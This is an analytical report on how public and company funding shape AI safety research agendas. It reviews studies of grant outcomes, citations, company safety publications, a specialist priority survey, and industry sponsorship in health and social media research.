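Using the whole shortlist gives the study a reasonable chance of detecting a large effect, but makes the comparison less fair. The panel may have preferred people already committed to alignment, who would have written more papers about it even without the money. Using only the closest cases reduces this bias, but leaves a sample so small that the study would probably detect only a dramatic change.

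If the award increased the share of safety papers from 40% to 50%, a study would need about 141 close winners and as many close losers to detect the change, or 72 of each if it used earlier papers. With 20 close winners and 20 close losers per round, the funder would need about seven rounds, or about four with the earlier papers, and the Alignment Project has held one.

The test would understate the effect if losing applicants found other funding. If a quarter of them received a similar grant elsewhere, a true effect of 20 points would appear as 15. The test also measures only the effect of winning the award, so it could miss the effect of the call for proposals. A physicist who spends four weeks developing an alignment project with an expert may keep working on it after losing.

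A study would gain little by adding the 700 or so proposals rejected in the first sift to its sample. It could compare the 101 shortlisted teams with the 101 best of the rejected ones, but only 59% of the shortlisted teams won, which dilutes the difference between the groups. The smallest detectable effect of an award would be about 20 points before using earlier papers, no better than with the shortlist alone. The shortlisted teams also received expert help, so the study couldn't separate the effect of that help from that of the money.

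#### Combining programmes

NIH's individual calls were no larger than this. In Myers's comparison of winners and losers, the average application to a targeted call was in a group of about 25, nine of which won. He could measure an effect because NIH had kept comparable records for many calls, which gave him 4,949 applications in total.

AI safety funders could do the same by agreeing on a shared consent form, scoring scale and list of topics. UK AISI's future academic grants, the Canadian programme and any new NSF call could take part. Each funder would still choose its own projects, and an outside team could hold the data so that no funder saw another's rejected proposals. Differences between programmes would complicate the analysis, so the team should compare winners and losers within each competition before combining the results.

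A lottery would make the comparison fairer. If a panel can't distinguish between 40 proposals and has money for 20, it can draw lots. The applicants' earlier commitment to alignment could then explain a difference between winners and losers only if, by chance, more of the committed applicants ended up in one group. A lottery doesn't solve the problem of sample size, and some panels would dislike giving up the final decision.

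UK AISI could still ask the 101 teams shortlisted in the first Alignment Project round for permission to study their records. The teams that weren't funded have little reason to reply, and a low response rate would shrink an already small sample. It would be much easier to ask for permission on the application form for the next programme.

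## Does company money change what AI researchers study?

Companies rarely publish a list of the researchers they turned down, so outsiders can't compare funded researchers with those who narrowly missed out, as they could for a public fund. The available studies compare published papers instead. When company-funded work looks different, there are at least three possible explanations. The money may have changed the questions that researchers ask, which was Yochai Benkler's worry about Amazon's programme with NSF. It may have changed their conclusions. Or the company may have chosen people who already worked on subjects it liked.

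### Citations in AI papers

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, compared about 49,800 papers published up to 2022 at ten leading AI conferences. They took the funders' names from the acknowledgements recorded in the Scopus database. One person checked the most frequent names and marked a funder as a company if it was neither public nor non-profit. A program then searched the rarer names for the same companies, so that "Google Cloud" counted as Google.

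By this count, companies helped fund 4% of papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. The fall after 2020 may only mean that companies now release more of their work on their own websites.

| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Average age of work cited | Citations going to the ten most-cited fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 4.79 years | 77% |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 4.92 years | 75% |
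| None | 19,820 | 10 | Just over 5 years | 72% |

The median company-funded paper has about twice as many citations as the median paper with public or non-profit money. This is a fairer comparison than another that Gnewuch and Ruas give, in which 12% of company-funded papers have a high citation impact, against 4% of those with public or non-profit money. These percentages are each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The company-funded group has an h-index of 570, which means that 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each. The other group is larger and has an h-index of 893, so its papers needed 893 citations to count as high-impact, while company-funded papers needed only 570.

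Funding also explains less of the variation in citations than Gnewuch and Ruas claim. They found a correlation of 0.133 and read it as 13.3% of the variation, but the share explained is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%.

The evidence on insularity is weaker still. The study compares papers with company funding, papers with public or non-profit funding, and papers with no funding. The share of citations going to company-funded papers is 2 percentage points higher in company-funded papers than the average across the three groups. That average includes the company-funded papers themselves, so the gap between them and the other two groups is 3 points. But the other two groups favour their own kind even more, which makes company-funded research the least insular of the three by this measure.

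Company-funded papers also cite slightly newer work than papers with public or non-profit money do, by 0.13 years, or about seven weeks. Language and vision research account for 58% of company-funded papers, and rapid progress in those subjects could explain a gap that small.

None of this shows that money changed anyone's research. A company that wants good results will look for researchers whose papers already attract citations. Companies also release tools that other researchers use and cite, such as Meta's PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. To separate these effects, a study would have to follow the same researchers before and after their first company grant.

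The last column of the table comes closest to measuring what researchers study, and the groups look similar in it. But the fields are very broad, so a researcher could switch from testing her sponsor's chatbot to making it faster without changing fields.

### What companies publish about safety

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined topics more closely. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They sorted the papers as follows:

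1. A search for words such as "safety", "bias" and "alignment" in titles and abstracts kept about half of them.
2. An OpenAI language model helped to decide which of these were really about safety and reliability, which left 1,178, and put each into one of eight categories.
3. Each institution received credit in proportion to its authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got half a paper.
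4. A separate keyword search looked for papers on risks that arise once people use AI in areas such as medicine and finance.

The companies' safety research focused on testing and on model alignment, which here means further training to make a model behave as intended. Most of this work concerned models before release. University researchers gave much more attention to ethics and bias. Papers on safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'.

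Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each collected far more citations for this work than any of the six universities. The totals depend heavily on a few famous papers. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that their data seem to omit OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, which alone has about 13,000 citations.

Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with the selected risks after release. Strauss and colleagues call this severe neglect, but the universities' share was only 6%. Dividing each group's count for each subject by its total output allows a more detailed comparison.

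| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
| False statements and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies wrote about errors twice as often as universities did, and about misinformation only a third as often. This fits the economic argument for public funding, since misinformation often harms people who never bought the product. However, the companies' rate for misinformation is based on the equivalent of only eight papers, and a keyword search misses any paper that describes the problem in other words.

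#### Are labs studying what they know best?

One view is that the difference in topics between company and university research is a sensible division of labour and has little to do with money. A frontier lab can retrain its model and test it months before outsiders see it, while a university with a hospital can watch doctors use the model.

The argument works well for medicine but badly for most other harms after release, because the companies also have the best data on those. They hold the records of what users asked, how the model answered and what went wrong. Strauss and colleagues note that outside researchers have to rely on press reports of incidents and a few public collections of chats. If labs published mainly on what they are best placed to study, they would publish a lot about how people use their products.

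Companies may well study harms in use without publishing what they find. A record that shows bias could help someone who sues the company, and users expect their conversations to stay private. Strauss and colleagues mention that companies revise their models in response to users' experience, which requires some internal research. Their count of papers therefore measures how much companies publish about harms in use, not how much companies know.

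They also attribute the emphasis on alignment partly to a belief in existential risk, which they regard as an ideology that spread from the labs to universities. Whether or not "ideology" is the right word, this explanation weakens the case that money accounts for the emphasis. Someone who joined Anthropic because she feared a catastrophe would probably work on alignment under any funder that let her.

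A more basic limit is that the study sorts authors by employer, so a Stanford professor with a grant from Google counts as academic. The study compares company staff with university staff and doesn't directly measure what happens when a company funds a university.

### What specialists want funded

Companies could have different priorities from universities and still be working on what matters most. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues is one way to check. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers on those subjects. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them rated the areas they knew. About half of those who gave their background worked in academia, and most of the others worked in industry or non-profits.

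Respondents stated how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, with two claims about each area:

- Importance: solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying the two averages, so the highest possible score was 25. The table lists the top five, followed by three areas that respondents considered important but hard.

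| Area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.1 |
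| Controlling access to models and securing their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 |
| Securing the supply chain for AI software and hardware | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.7 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself to outside computers | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.0 |

The $10 million test makes the ranking useful for a modest grant programme. NSF and Open Philanthropy planned to spend that much each year on their joint programme, though across many subjects. But an area that required $100 million over ten years would score badly on the test even if it were the best investment available. Many of the hard areas are also security engineering, which the labs would have to do on their own systems, so a university grant could fund only part of the work.

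Most of the top areas had only three or four raters, so one person changing an answer by a single point can move an average by 0.25 or more, enough to reorder the list. O'Brien and colleagues also listed 15 promising areas that were supposed to average at least 4 on both questions, but two fall short on tractability. One of them, the study of how language models reason, scored 3.5 and also appears on their list of hard areas.

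#### Where the two lists meet

The specialists broadly want the kind of research that companies already publish. Six of the ten areas the specialists ranked highest concern tests for dangerous abilities, and testing is one of the companies' two main subjects. If company money leads more researchers to work on testing, these specialists would mostly welcome it.

The lists differ more on AI agents. Respondents ranked monitoring agents fourth, and two areas concerning groups of interacting agents seventh and eighth. Strauss and colleagues found that company research on agent safety was notably absent, although companies were already competing to sell agents. Their data end in March 2025, and companies may have done more since. Google DeepMind, for example, helps fund the Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research on interacting agents.

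The survey can't show whether companies neglect harms that arise after release, because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance and social research and used a definition of severe harm weighted towards catastrophes. A hiring tool that treats older applicants slightly worse might affect millions of people without causing 100 deaths or $10 billion in measurable damage.

Respondents also ranked traditional machine learning theory low, including research on how training reduces a model's error. The Alignment Project funds research of this kind through the Stanford work on optimisers. The fund and the specialists may have different time horizons, because few theories produce measurable safety gains within two years. But a funder that followed the survey would give outside researchers more money for testing and less for theory, the reverse of the division of labour that OpenAI recommends.

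### Research with people

Some research gaps have causes that have little to do with companies. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked why so few safety researchers collect data from people through interviews, surveys or experiments. They surveyed 93 specialists in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17.

A researcher could test whether a chatbot makes lonely people dependent on it by having a second AI model play the lonely user. This is cheap and fast, but it may not measure what happens to a person. Bo and colleagues draw a warning from research on explainable AI, where experiments showed that a system's explanations can lead people to trust it too much, although developers had assumed that explanations would help people make better decisions.

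Respondents from all disciplines agreed that studies with people are valuable. The main obstacles were time, money and access to participants, and many also described tensions with their mentors or institutions. Technical researchers tended to value such studies less and to collaborate less with other disciplines. One interviewee complained that colleagues like to reduce a complicated harm to a "totally arbitrary" scale from 0 to 100.

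About 71% of the survey's respondents worked in academia, so pressure from an employer in the AI industry can't be the main reason they do so little of this research. Strauss and colleagues found little research on persuasion or flattery at either companies or universities, and researchers can hardly study these subjects without participants. A funder could pay for participants and staff time, but money alone would not persuade computer scientists to accept interviews as evidence.

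Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference, and they acknowledge that the people who volunteered for interviews were probably already interested in research with human subjects. Researchers across the field may be less enthusiastic.

### The record in other industries

The wider evidence on sponsorship comes mostly from health. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies of how companies influence the choice of research questions. In 19 of them, industry tended to favour research on products, processes or activities that companies could sell, according to Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion*. Food companies, for instance, typically funded research on single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, instead of on whole diets.

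*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* gives another example, an analysis of projects sponsored by food companies. About 40% of the projects looked at lack of exercise as a cause of conditions such as obesity and diabetes, and 10% looked at highly processed food. Even if every project on exercise were honest, the research as a whole would make food look less important as a cause than it is.

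Sponsorship can also affect a study's design. The same article cites a 2006 overview of drug trials, which found that most company-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Such trials can't show that a competitor's drug works better. Similarly, an AI company could fund a rigorous test of its new model against its old one without finding out, or having to publish, that a competitor's model is safer.

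Many studies also link company funding to conclusions that favour the sponsor. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* describes this link as well established across many fields, whatever the quality of a study's methods. But the size of the effect depends on what researchers count. *The characteristics and extent of food industry involvement in peer-reviewed research articles* reports that, in ten leading nutrition journals in 2018, 55.6% of articles with food industry involvement had findings that favoured the industry, against 9.7% of a random sample without it. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an estimate that industry-funded nutrition studies report only 3.2% more positive findings.

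The large gap in the 2018 journals may come partly from the choice of questions. The share of articles unfavourable to the industry was similar in both groups. Many independent nutrition papers probably have no bearing on any company's product, so their findings can't favour one, and companies have little reason to fund such studies.

#### How far this carries over to computing

The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) lists the industries covered by the 36 studies in the review, including tobacco, drugs, food, mining, chemicals and alcohol, but not computing. The literature search ended in 2017, before anyone sold access to a large language model. This type of review also maps the available studies without combining them into one estimate, so 19 out of 36 does not mean that a sponsor has a 53% chance of changing a research agenda.

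AI companies also have different incentives from tobacco companies, which gained nothing from research confirming that their product was dangerous because they could not remove the danger. An AI company can often fix a flaw that researchers find, and may gain customers by doing so. The comparison with tobacco fits better where the harm comes from how the company makes money, for example if it earns more when people grow dependent on its chatbot.

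Even in older fields, researchers disagree about whether company money distorts academic agendas. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* notes that some studies found a clear skew and others found no significant one. Many of these studies relied on interviews or surveys, which may miss influences that researchers don't notice themselves.

Corporations and Health's *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* summarises the reviewers' recommendations: better disclosure, more money for independent research and strict rules for dealings between research institutes and companies. A well-designed joint public-private programme would meet the recommendations on disclosure and rules, but it wouldn't provide more money for independent research.

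### The closest comparison: social media

Social media companies are more like AI companies than food producers are, because social media companies also control data that researchers need. Google, Meta and Microsoft belong to both groups. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It looked for authors who had recently worked for or received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, or who had worked with the companies' staff.

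Bak-Coleman and colleagues found company ties for 49% of the papers, but readers could identify them from the paper itself in only 20%. They then used the papers' shared references to divide the research into five subjects. Company ties were unusually common in studies of why people share misinformation and unusually rare in studies of how the platforms work. A focus on users suits the companies because it places responsibility on the person who shares a false headline rather than on the system that spreads it.

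The other three subjects had about the average share of company ties. One was mental health, where the platforms have a lot to lose. If companies were steering research away from every embarrassing subject, ties should have been rare there too. Ties also don't indicate what a paper concluded, so the companies may have preferred to influence mental health research in other ways, or not at all.

The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. This looks more like a lasting relationship with chosen researchers than an attempt to redirect a whole field, though either can change what the field publishes. Suppose 50 researchers study users, 50 study platforms, and each writes two papers a year. If a company gives grants to 20 of those who study users, and they then write four papers a year, papers on users rise from 100 to 140, and from 50% of the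 total to 58%, although nobody has changed subject.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also compared journal editors' CVs with published funding statements and public lists of awards. Those public sources showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. If company funding of AI researchers is equally underreported, many papers that Gnewuch and Ruas classed as having no company money did have some, and the true differences between the groups could be larger than the ones they measured.

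### Which explanation fits best

The evidence that company money changes what researchers study is suggestive. Company researchers favour testing and alignment, and companies that fund social media research are linked more often to studies of users than of platforms. Both patterns fit the companies' interests. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether the companies changed researchers' priorities or supported people who already shared the companies' priorities, and the AI studies don't settle this either.

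Companies' choice of researchers is probably a large part of the explanation, because a company doesn't have to pressure anyone if it can fund people whose work it already likes. Researchers also choose companies, but *The 'snowball effect'*, an article on alcohol industry funding, notes that there is little research on how academics decide whether to seek such money.

None of the AI studies compared the findings of company-funded and independent papers, so they provide no evidence on whether company money changes conclusions. The health research gives good reason to make that comparison. It would have to cover study designs as well as results, because the cancelled alcohol trial shows that a design can favour one answer before anyone collects data.

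The best causal evidence, Babina and colleagues' study of federal funding cuts, suggests that a shift from public to private money can reduce publishing and increase patenting, but it doesn't show that researchers moved to subjects companies preferred.

None of these studies separates out programmes funded jointly with public and company money. Gnewuch and Ruas placed every paper in one of three groups, so a paper that listed both NSF and Amazon as funders would not appear separately. Strauss and colleagues sorted by employer, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted any company tie, whether or not a government also paid.

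The NSF-Amazon programme would suit such a study unusually well because its firewall prevented Amazon from picking researchers it liked. If the programme's papers differed from those of similar projects that NSF funded alone, the likely causes would therefore be the wording of the call, the terms of the award or the researchers' own decision to apply.
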